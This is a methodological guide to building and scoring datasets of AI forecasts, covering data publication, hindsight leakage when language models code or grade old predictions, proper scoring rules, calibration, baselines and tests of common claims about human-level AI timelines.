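A compiler should give each estimate of algorithmic progress its own row, listing the task, score level, compute range, period, reference method and whether the estimate includes distilled models. A forecaster can then choose a figure that fits the question. The choice can change a forecast greatly. According to Ho's article, Cotra's forecast of AGI around 2050 may have been more than a decade too late because its figure for algorithmic progress was too low.

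## Publishing the dataset and keeping it correct

Grace could find the mistake in the 2012 study because its data were public. Anyone compiling a dataset should publish enough for a stranger to repeat every step from the original source to the result.

| What to publish | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every row, with definitions of the fields | Recalculate the totals |
| Archived copies of the sources | Check a quotation after the web page changes or disappears |
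| The coding rules | Code a sample themselves and compare |
| Deleted entries, with reasons | Reverse a deletion they disagree with |
| Old versions and a dated change log | Repeat an earlier analysis on the same data |
| A licence | Correct, extend and republish the data |

Copyright may prevent the compiler from republishing whole articles, but each row can link to a copy in a public web archive.

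Checking that subtotals add up to the total can reveal discrepancies. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, ends with predictions for the next twelve months and has a public scorecard for its earlier ones. In July 2026 the scorecard covered 59 graded predictions, but its breakdown by topic added up to 57. The breakdown omitted one hit and one miss, perhaps because each was the only prediction on its topic.

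### How four projects handle changes

AI Impacts kept its deleted entries but continued to edit the live spreadsheet. It warns that the current data may not match the description on its web page, which dates from May 2015 and was last updated in December 2020. A reader who counts more than 65 predictions today can't easily tell whether the page was wrong or somebody added rows. The AI Impacts wiki has a CC0 licence, which lets anyone reuse its content without giving credit. The dataset is in a linked spreadsheet, though, so it would be safer to state the licence there too.

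Epoch AI also uses an open licence and keeps a log of changes to the documentation and fields. In June 2024, for example, it redefined its confidence labels in terms of 90% intervals, and in May 2025 it changed the formula for the power used in training. The log doesn't list the affected rows, so a user whose results change between two downloads has to compare the files to find out why.

METR's public repository holds the data from both before and after the January 2026 revision. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old data, because some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to the testing software, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. METR tested an early GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks using its old software, before their developer withdrew them. If METR had overwritten the old file, it would have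 lost its only estimates for 19 models, some of which nobody could have measured again.

The State of AI Report has the strictest rule about wording. It never edits a prediction after publication or quietly changes a verdict. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model is still listed as a miss, even though it came true later. The share of full hits still changes as new verdicts come in. It was 53% in July 2026 and 48% after the 2026 report, and both figures are on the same page, so anyone quoting the share needs to give a date.

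The compiler can leave the original wording unchanged, keep deleted rows and save a complete copy at each release. The change log should have one line for every altered value, with the date, the row, the old and new values, the reason for the change and who noticed the problem.

### Which figures forecasters could have seen

Economists have long dealt with data that change after publication. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps a dataset of every vintage of major US economic series. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) used it to test forecasting methods on past data. Each forecast could use only the vintage available in the month being simulated, and was scored against the first published figure for the quarter.

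The 2025 survey of AI forecasts shows what can go wrong without vintages. The organisers gave participants a baseline of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2024, but the OpenAI figure in that total was from August. With hindsight, Epoch AI estimates that the December total was about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion. Compared with the revised baseline, this looks like a forecast of 2.5-fold growth, but compared with the figure that participants saw, it was 3.4-fold. An analyst who stored only the revised figure would credit the forecasters with data they never had and conclude that they expected slower growth than they did. (The old baseline explains only part of their error, since tripling $6.4 billion would still have given just $19.2 billion, far below the actual figure.)

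Participants in the same survey saw different baselines because the organisers updated them several weeks after launch. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was 55% before OpenAI announced o3 and 71.7% afterwards, and some participants reasoned from the lower figure. The dataset should therefore record when each person answered and what the survey page showed at the time.

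### How errors surface

Epoch AI's article on the survey originally gave 66.3% as the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, but Epoch AI later changed this to 72.6%. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled its error from 6.3 to 12.6 points. The edit note gives no date or reason, and the article's appendix still compares the forecast with 66.3%. Epoch AI also calculated that 85.8% of participants' 80% intervals contained the OSWorld result, but readers can't tell which result it used. Generating every table and statistic from the dataset by program would keep them consistent, because one correction would update them all.

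A major update to OSWorld in July 2025 altered most of its tasks, and about 10% of the tasks rely on live data from the web. Scores from the start and end of 2025 may therefore come from substantially different tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct its description of a survey result, though the number didn't change. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys more than 300 experts. In November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute had instead asked experts "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match at the end of 2030, according to the question quoted in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025).

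The answer to that question is a forecast of the share of votes, which can be very different from the probability of the scenario. Suppose Ann thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance. She expects 95% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Ben thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and he expects 65% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. Both would forecast a 23% share for "rapid", although Ben thinks it is three times as likely as Ann does.

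Ann: 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 15% = 23%

Ben: 0.30 × 65% + 0.70 × 5% = 23%

Ben thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ann does, but both should answer 23% because the institute scores the question by squared error, which rewards forecasting the average outcome. Under absolute error, the best answers would be 15% for Ann and 5% for Ben.

The institute asked the question indirectly because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone will be able to count the panel's votes. After the criticism, it changed the wording in the report and its online announcement, but maintained that the error had no large effect on its overall results. Changing the wording can't show what the experts meant. At least one participant said he had answered as if the question were about the probability of the scenario, and others may have done the same.

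A row for this forecast should include the exact question, give the target as "share of panelists" and leave the probability field empty. It should also link to both versions of the report, because the old claim still circulates. An automatically generated summary under the institute's announcement still presents a "23% chance" of very rapid progress as the experts' forecast.

Readers found this error without any reward, but a compiler can also pay for corrections. Arb Research offered $10 for finding a mistake in its data on science fiction writers' predictions. A reader found that one entry in a set mostly about the year 2000 was about the year 3000, so Arb moved it to a list of unresolved predictions and credited the reader in its change log.

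### Extracting and grading predictions with language models

Language models make reading old texts much faster and cheaper. *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight* (Karpathy, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking to grade the comments in 930 discussions from December 2015 on a technology forum, which took about an hour and cost about $58. Arb's project on three writers took weeks, not counting the time spent collecting texts.

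Grades from a language model still need checking. The blog post *evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (2025) compares a person's reading of a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo with OpenAI's o3-mini's. The person found 33 predictions. The model found 29, and the person judged 23 of them valid, including two that the person had missed. But the model also merged separate predictions, made up deadlines and graded a prediction about 2030 as if its date had already passed.

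The grades were worse than the extraction. On a scale from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right), the model's grades differed from the person's by 0.75 on average. Judging by the post's yearly counts, giving every prediction a 2 would have reduced the average difference to about 0.66. The model had no web search, and newer models would probably do better.

Spicer got better agreement on Asimov's article, with identical grades for seven of the ten predictions that both the model and Arb's readers had found. But he had adjusted the instructions a few times to bring the model's grades closer to Arb's. Agreement on the predictions used for tuning is likely to overstate agreement on new ones, so the final check needs a fresh sample.

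### When the coder knows what happened

A grader has to know the outcome, and Karpathy's instructions explicitly ask for hindsight, but someone coding a prediction should not use hindsight. Suppose an interviewee in 1995 expected an event "before too long", which could mean 5 years or 15. A coder who knows that the event happened in 2007 may settle on 15 and turn a miss into a hit. Both people and models can make this mistake, but a compiler can look for people who don't know the outcome, while a model may have read about the outcomes of most famous predictions.

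Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events does not reliably stop it from using that knowledge. *ExAnte* (2025) tested models told to use only knowledge from before a given date. With plain instructions, Claude and GPT-4o revealed later knowledge in 64–84% of cases and Gemini in 9–49%. One model given a 2010 cutoff wrote that the television series *Game of Thrones* ran from 2011 to 2019. Asking models to check their own answers reduced the leakage.

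Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Who Warmed the Archives?*, measured how present-day knowledge can affect the coding of old texts. Six language models read 702 passages about the weather, mostly in German and dating from 1500 to 2000, and rated the temperature from −3 to +3. Creanga and Dinu compared the ratings with an index compiled by climate historians. All six models rated later passages as too warm relative to earlier ones, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century, or 0.65 to 1.7 points over five centuries.

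Ordinary accuracy checks could miss this. The passage's year explained only about 1–5% of the variation in the errors. The best model's ratings correlated with the historians' index about as well as those of a simple word-counting method, but the model's average error was almost twice as large.

Creanga and Dinu think the models were projecting today's warmer climate onto the past. Removing dates from the passages barely changed the trend in the four models they retested, but the old spelling could still have indicated a passage's age. Making the same assumption about every text should also bias a model about equally in every century, so the cause of the trend is less certain than the trend itself. If a model coded AI predictions with a similar bias, the dataset could show forecasters becoming more optimistic over the decades even if only the coding errors had changed.

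A compiler can test directly whether a model remembers the outcomes. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes such a recall test. For AI predictions, the compiler would give the model the speaker's name and the date, but not the passage, and ask whether the prediction came true.

Arunkumar and colleagues show that such a test needs a careful baseline. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter was above 2%. Random guessing should score 0.5 on their measure, but models that could not have been trained on the answers scored up to 0.64, because strong quarters cluster in certain periods. The fair baseline was small models trained only on text from before each outcome, which scored 0.48 on the same questions. Six of the seven modern models did significantly better than that, so they had probably memorized some of the outcomes.

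Remembering an outcome doesn't always distort a model's judgement. *What Language Models Add to Healthcare-Equity Rankings* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model from before 2020 and current models rated the same texts about healthcare companies. It found that hindsight gave the current models a negligible advantage in predicting returns one and three months ahead, but the twelve-month result was inconclusive. Models may remember much more about famous AI predictions than about the share prices of small companies, so the compiler still has to check for hindsight.

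Web search adds another source of leaks. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimates that about 1.65% of search results in a test on past questions contained later knowledge, and finds no material effect on accuracy. If leaks were independent, a model that looked at 50 results would still have a 56% chance of seeing at least one. Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*, avoided live search by saving about 16 million documents when they wrote their questions. Claude Opus 4.7, whose training data ran past the date of the questions, still seemed to use later knowledge.

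### A blind check on a sample

To check whether hindsight has affected the coding, people should recode a random sample without seeing the model's answers and, where possible, without seeing the speaker's name or the outcome. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) used a similar method to check one model's ratings of the reasoning in other models' forecasts. People rated 170 items without knowing which model had written the reasoning or how the rating model had scored it. Over 94% of their ratings were within one point of the rating model's on a five-point scale.

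The compiler should compare the errors for events that happened with the errors for events that didn't, because high agreement alone doesn't rule out hindsight bias. Here is an invented sample of 200 predictions with vague deadlines.

| | Model's deadline later than people's | Same | Model's deadline earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event has since happened (100) | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| Event has not happened (100) | 10 | 60 | 30 |
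| All (200) | 40 | 120 | 40 |

The model tended to choose later deadlines when the event had happened and earlier ones when it hadn't, which suggests that the outcome influenced its choices. A bias like this doesn't show in the overall counts, because the model chose later and earlier deadlines equally often.

The people in the sample may know the outcomes too, especially for famous predictions. A second test avoids this problem by changing the date, as *Fake Date Tests* (2026) does for economic forecasts. The compiler gives the model the same passage twice, once with the real date and once with a false one. The model should assign "before too long" the same number of years both times, unless the passage gives a reason for the difference. If the numbers differ systematically, people should recode all the vague deadlines, and the compiler should publish both sets of codes.

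## Resolving and scoring predictions

Knowing the outcome can influence the verdict as easily as it can influence the coding, so the compiler should write the resolution rule before checking the outcome. For old predictions, one person can write the rule from the coded record without looking up what happened, and another can apply it.

*Question writing*, a guide for people who write questions for the forecasting site Metaculus, recommends leaving little room for discretion, defining terms with extra care and using an authoritative source that will still be available when the question is resolved. Here is a possible rule for R's invented prediction that some AI system would score at least 80% on exam T by the end of 2024.

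| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| What counts | At least 80% on version 1, with one attempt per question |
| Where to look | The official leaderboard, or its last archived copy if the site closes |
| Deadline | Attempt by 31 December 2024, result public by 31 March 2025 |
| The organisers withdraw the exam early | Use its replacement if they publish a conversion, otherwise annul |
| The evidence is unclear | Two graders decide separately, and a third settles any difference |

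Metaculus' *Official Competition Rules for the Bridgewater Open Forecasting Tournament* provide for annulling ambiguous questions, which removes them from the scores. The compiler can apply the same rule to predictions about a category that a company abolishes, such as OpenAI's rating for persuasion risk. The rule has to apply regardless of what happened before the withdrawal. If the compiler annulled R's prediction only when no system had yet reached 80%, predictions about withdrawn exams could count as hits but never as misses.

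Scoring predictions before their deadlines causes a similar bias. If someone in 2026 scores the predictions for 2030 that have already come true and leaves out the rest as not yet due, every scored prediction will be a success. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be checked by now.

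Even careful rules sometimes leave a question impossible to resolve. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues had AI agents write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. An expert forecaster checked 100 by hand and found three that nobody could resolve. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources named for the other two did not publish the required figures. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need annulling, compared with about 8% on Metaculus, but their 95% interval of 1.1–8.4% includes the Metaculus rate.

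The agents gave the wrong resolution for four of the 100 questions. They had particular trouble confirming that something obscure had not happened, because a lack of news about it proves little. Checking by hand took 13 minutes per question on average, so 500 predictions would take over 100 hours.

Graders should also have no stake in the result. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong had volunteers judge 172 predictions about 2009 from a book by Ray Kurzweil. In one group, 42% of the assessments were true or weakly true, and in a second group 30% were. Kurzweil had credited himself with 102 correct out of 108, or 127 out of 147 on another count. He divided the text into fewer predictions than Armstrong did, which could explain some of the gap. The two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points even without a personal stake, so grading still depends on judgement, and the dataset should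 keep each grader's verdict.

### Three scoring formulas

For a yes-or-no question, let p be the stated probability and y the outcome (1 or 0).

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

As with the Brier score, a lower logarithmic score is better. Both rules are strictly proper, meaning forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. For the Brier score, someone who believes the chance is q but states p should expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is zero when p equals q.

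Good and McCarthy, who both appear in the prediction table, helped develop this theory. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the logarithmic score to Good in 1952 and the first clear statement of the principle to McCarthy in 1956.

Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not a strictly proper scoring rule. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the count ignores differences between forecasts on the same side of the threshold, so 51% and 99% earn the same credit.

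Two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose Dana gives each of five events a 98% chance, Eli gives each a 60% chance, and four of the five happen.

| | Dana (98%) | Eli (60%) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right side of 50% | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Tie |
| Average Brier score | 0.192 | 0.200 | Dana |
| Average logarithmic score | 0.80 | 0.59 | Eli |

Dana's one failed forecast receives a penalty of 0.96 under the Brier score, where the maximum for a single question is 1. Under the logarithmic score the penalty is 3.9, and it would have been 6.9 if she had said 99.9%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests that the Brier score may suit cases where overconfidence is less dangerous. Eli's forecasts were safer for a reader who would ignore anything with a 2% chance.

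Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. But *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) cites a comparison of UK inflation forecasts in which several rules gave similar rankings. The compiler should choose the main rule before scoring any predictions, and publish the other as a check.

The logarithmic score becomes infinite if someone gives 0% to an event that happens, so a compiler who reads "AI will never do this" as 0% needs a floor, such as 1%. Recording errors are another reason to have one. Suppose an event is certain but graders record 2% of such events wrongly. A forecaster who says 99.9% should expect a logarithmic score of 0.139, while one who says 98% should expect a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.098. Paleka and colleagues show that such errors can reward forecasters for avoiding extreme probabilities.

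Many AI forecasts concern a date or an amount. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) handles these by adding up the Brier score at every possible threshold:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the actual result, F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to a result of x or less, and 1[x ≥ y] is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Suppose a forecaster gives equal chances to an achievement arriving at the start of 2026, 2028 or 2032, and it arrives at the start of 2028. F is 1/3 from the start of 2026 to the start of 2028, while 1[x ≥ y] is 0, and 2/3 from then until the start of 2032, while 1[x ≥ y] is 1.

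CRPS = 2 × (1/3)² + 4 × (1/3)² = 0.67 years

When a forecaster names a single date, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so a forecast of 2030 that misses by 2 years scores 2 years. This lets the compiler compare single dates with full probability distributions.

### How many questions a calibration curve needs

To draw a calibration curve, the compiler groups forecasts by their stated probability and plots the share of events in each group that happened. With n independent questions at probability p, that share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 70% forecasts, this is 14 percentage points with 10 questions and 4.6 points with 100, and getting within 5 points at 95% confidence takes about 320 questions. A curve with ten groups needs roughly 2,600 questions in total for the same precision, so a dataset with 100 scored forecasts can support two or three broad groups at most.

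A forecast can also be well calibrated without being useful. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the others. One in five of the 10% forecasts comes true, so the calibration is worse, but the average Brier score improves from 0.0099 to 0.0085.

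The Brier score can be split to show both qualities:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + uncertainty

Refinement measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happened. On the questions from Bosse and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini had a slightly lower calibration error than GPT-5 (0.015 against 0.018), but GPT-5 had the better Brier score (0.149 against 0.155) because its refinement was higher.

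Comparing two forecasters takes many questions too. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* describes a simulation in which one forecaster always knew the true probabilities. A rival whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average still won about 24% of 50-question contests. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* says telling a good forecaster from a great one takes over 1,000 hard questions.

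### Verdicts without probabilities

Most published predictions don't include a probability, so graders usually give them verdicts, such as hit or miss. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its success rate is 48% if only hits count, or 57% if partials get half credit. How partials are counted matters more for the latest forecasts, because they make up five of the ten from 2025 but only eight of the 59 before that.

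The authors grade themselves and advise readers to treat partials with suspicion. They also publish a reason for each verdict, so anyone can regrade the forecasts. On the scorecard, the State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027*, at least three verdicts look generous:

- A 2021 forecast said that a small image-recognition model would match a record accuracy of 90.88% with a tenth of the parameters. The model cited as evidence reached 89.53% with about a fifth. The authors wrote that it "almost matched" and counted a hit.
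- A 2023 forecast said that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running AI models. The authors later broadened this to "acquires or builds", despite their policy of never editing a forecast, and counted a hit.
- Another 2023 forecast expected an investigation into a generative AI company over the 2024 US election. The verdict was a partial, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time."

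Changing all three to misses would lower the rates only to 45% and 54%. The authors have also sometimes scored strictly. Their definition of a partial includes forecasts with the right trend but the wrong company, yet they scored a forecast about Apple as a miss even though the State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* says it had the right trend and the wrong protagonist.

Another forecast was that opposition to data centres would sway some US elections in 2026. The authors graded it partially correct before the November vote because the effect on the results was still unknown, but a compiler should have left it unresolved.

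The authors say that their misses were more often about timing than direction. In 2018, they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war. They graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. Their explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a prediction without a final date can always come true later. Some misses did get the direction wrong, such as the prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, when it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025. Setting both a one-year and a three-year deadline when writing each forecast would show how many misses were merely early.

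Results by subject are available for 57 forecasts made from 2018 to 2024:

| Subject | With half credit | Hits | Partials | Misses | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 75% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| Policy | 67% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Biology, safety and media (combined) | 67% | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Research | 63% | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| Hardware | 44% | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Geopolitics | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
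| Investment | 38% | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The authors conclude that they were better at predicting technology and its builders than at predicting dealmakers and governments. The policy row doesn't fit that conclusion well, and the lowest-scoring rows contain very few predictions. In geopolitics, changing one miss to a hit would raise the rate from 38% to 63%.

### Question difficulty and baselines

A hit rate means little unless readers know how likely the events were. Someone who gets nine out of ten predictions right on events with a 95% chance has done slightly worse than expected, while someone who gets three out of ten right on events with a 10% chance has done three times as well as expected.

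The State of AI Report argues that most of its forecasts concerned unlikely events, but some of its correct forecasts were safer. In 2019 it predicted that no self-driving company would exceed 15 million miles that year, and the highest figure on the scorecard is 1.45 million. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) provides an outside estimate of difficulty for the eight forecasts from 2020. The median answer was four, and the report later counted five as correct. The 31 people who answered therefore gave the average forecast about an even chance, and one extra correct forecast is weak evidence of skill.

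Easy predictions can score well even when scoring rewards specificity, because a prediction of inaction can be both specific and easy. The Laboratory of Law and Artificial Intelligence's *Legal AI Predictions 2025 for the U.S* scores 141 predictions by multiplying accuracy by specificity. Predictions about regulation did best, and some of these were that Congress would not act.

Splitting a prediction in two can also add a part that is easy to get right. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first part false and the second true.

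Baselines measure difficulty in a way that doesn't depend on the grader. The simplest are "no change" and the trend, which extends recent growth. In an invented example, the best score on an exam was 35% a year ago and is 50% now. The question is whether it will reach 60% in another year, and it reaches 70%.

| | Predicted score | Error | Chance of at least 60% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
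| Forecaster | 62% | 8 points | 60% | 0.16 |
| No change | 50% | 20 points | 2% | 0.96 |
| Trend | 65% | 5 points | 75% | 0.06 |

The trend's 75% comes from its past errors. When the compiler applied the same rule to 20 earlier cases, the result fell more than 5 points below the line in five of them. The compiler gives "no change" 2% instead of 0% to keep its logarithmic score finite. The forecaster scores better than "no change" but worse than the trend. The compiler would average such comparisons over all the questions.

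The details of the baseline also need to be set in advance. For example, extending the exam's growth in percentage terms instead of points would predict 71%. The baseline should use the data as it stood when the forecast was made. Both baseline rules can be hard to beat, as the Forecasting Research Institute found in its 2022 tournament.

Forecasters and baselines must answer the same questions. In its 2024 tournament for AI forecasting bots, Metaculus provisionally ranked one bot 40th among the bots but first in a comparison with professional forecasters. The bot had given a 1% chance to a song winning an award, and the song won. The professionals hadn't forecast that question, so it counted only in the first ranking.

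Even when forecasters answer the same questions, their average scores can hide which kinds of question each forecaster is good at. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with even odds and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who is perfect on the rare events but has no skill on the others gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but improves the even-odds score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better (lower) average of about 0.10. If rare events matter most to the reader, the compiler should score them separately.

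### Questions with a shared cause

The calculations above assume independent questions. Ten questions about whether ten companies will adopt a new AI model may all depend on whether its developer releases it. If the release decides every answer, the ten questions are one observation. With a correlation of r between each pair of outcomes, a standard approximation is

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

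For ten questions, a correlation of 0.2 gives 3.6 and a correlation of 0.8 gives 1.2.

Metaculus asked, for each of 15 countries, whether it would confirm cases of a strain of mpox, and judged that the set should count as more than one question but fewer than 15. For groups of N logically related questions, it proposed weighting each by log₂(N + 1)/(N + 1), so that three questions count as 1.5 and ten as about 3.1. The weights are partly a matter of judgement, but they can change the results considerably. In the 2024 tournament, weighting moved one bot from 13th to 6th and another from 18th to 36th.

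When the outcomes of questions depend on each other, gambling can also improve a forecaster's chance of ranking first. Suppose ten questions all depend on the result of an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain scores either 0 or 1. The gambler's expected score is worse, at 0.5, but they have an even chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top performer in a large field may have won through this kind of overconfidence.

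Before looking at outcomes, a compiler can record the event on which each prediction mainly depends. To estimate the uncertainty in a score, the compiler then resamples whole groups of predictions that share an event, instead of single predictions. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, with forecasts made at different times, so that a lucky guess about one election helps in only one period.

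## Testing claims about long-range predictions

Four claims about predictions of human-level AI are especially common: that the predicted date is always about twenty years away, that people predict it will arrive within their own lifetimes, that early researchers were wildly optimistic, and that experts predict no better than anyone else.

None of the four claims holds as a general rule. Many people predict that AI is about twenty years away, but most give a different answer. Many expect AI within their lifetimes, but their age has almost no relation to the date they predict. A few famous early researchers were far too optimistic, but a survey from 1972 suggests that the wider field was not. The comparison of experts with non-experts relied on the misread spreadsheet column, though experts' dates look unreliable for other reasons. Most of the evidence comes from the MIRI dataset.

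### "Always about twenty years away"

Armstrong and Sotala found a cluster of predictions 16 to 25 years ahead. It contained 21 of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones, or 36% of all predictions. They mention that predictors may choose a date about twenty years away because it makes their work seem important, and they will probably have retired before anyone can prove them wrong.

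Armstrong later recounted the predictions by occupation. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* gives his figures:

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | 75 years or more ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are consistent with groups of about 13, 22, 15 and 8 predictions, so one prediction changes the AGI researchers' figure by 8 points. Armstrong still sees a clear preference for 10–25 years in every group except "others", but nearly two-thirds of all the predictions fall outside that range.

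The claim that AI is "always" the same number of years away implies that the predicted wait does not shrink over time. If everyone instead expected AI around a fixed date, such as 2030, the wait would shrink as that date approached, and its correlation with the date of the prediction would be strongly negative. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, so the predicted wait did not shrink. With about 60 predictions, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.37.

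People before and after 2000 also expected AI to be a similar number of years away. The share expecting it within any given number of years never differs by more than about 15 percentage points between the two periods. The median predicted date moved from 2024 to 2042. This fits the joke that AI recedes as people approach it, but most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so they are weak evidence about the longer run.

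Predicting the same wait for AI year after year is not necessarily a mistake. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will always put the median arrival date 20 years away, because 0.966²⁰ is about 0.5. AI Impacts points out that some reasonable beliefs look the same after time has passed, but that a constant predicted wait is still some evidence that people are not using what they learn from year to year.

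Surveys more directly contradict the claim that human-level AI is always the same number of years away. Large surveys of machine-learning researchers put it about 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

### "Within their own lifetimes"

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. In its strict form, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. A 30-year-old might expect AI in 50 years and a 60-year-old in 20, which would produce a strong negative correlation between age and the predicted number of years until AI. AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017, which is practically zero.

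Armstrong and Sotala tested the law differently. They could estimate the speaker's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI's arrival within five years of the speaker's expected death. They concluded that the law was false in their data.

The looser claim, that people expect to live to see AI, is true of many of them. The median prediction is only 30 years ahead, and most people under 50 can expect to live that long. In 1961, when he was 33, Marvin Minsky said that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", according to Muehlhauser. But a young researcher who chose a date on purely technical grounds would often choose one within their lifetime too. The tiny correlation with age suggests that hoping to live to see AI has little effect on the dates people choose, though a sample this small could miss a modest effect.

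### "Early researchers were wildly optimistic"

Some early AI predictions were too optimistic. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. AI Impacts notes that all six statements in its dataset from before 1980 looked less than 30 years ahead, which is the dataset's median. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the probability that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%.

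That calculation treats the six statements as independent, but early AI scientists influenced one another. Minsky said in 1961 that he believed Simon and his colleagues shared his view. The calculation also assumes that nobody picked 1980 as the cut-off after seeing the early dates. All six are public statements rather than survey answers.

The only known survey from the period found something different. In 1972 it asked British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence when computers would reach adult human level. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years and 42% said more than 50. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results, but AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that he wrote little about the method and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

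*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) gives the median answer as 50 years, longer than in almost any survey since. The poll seems to have offered no option between 20 and 50 years, so some people who chose 50 might have preferred 35. If the real views of those who chose 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, still slightly longer than the 20 to 40 years typical of surveys since 2005.

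A letter from the same year supports the survey. Writing to Michie from Stanford University (1972), John McCarthy said that programs more intelligent than people were probably possible, but that nobody knew how long they would take because some fundamental discoveries were still missing. The earliest similar remark by McCarthy that Muehlhauser could find was from 1977, five years after this letter. McCarthy had probably changed his mind by 1972. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

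There is no known survey of the field from the 1950s or 1960s, when optimism was highest. Muehlhauser found that most early AI publications did not say how fast the field would advance, and suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, McCarthy and Minsky failed to convince John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs.

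The claim therefore fits several of the best-known researchers up to about 1970. A 1972 poll is evidence against extending it to the whole field, because 42% of the people polled expected to wait more than 50 years.

### Why every expired prediction looks too early

The 1972 answers also show how censoring distorts a failure rate. When Grace wrote about them in January 2015, only the answers of 20 years or less had failed, and almost three-quarters of the total were still open. The share of failures in the same set of answers rose to nearly 60% in 2022, when the 50-year answers expired.

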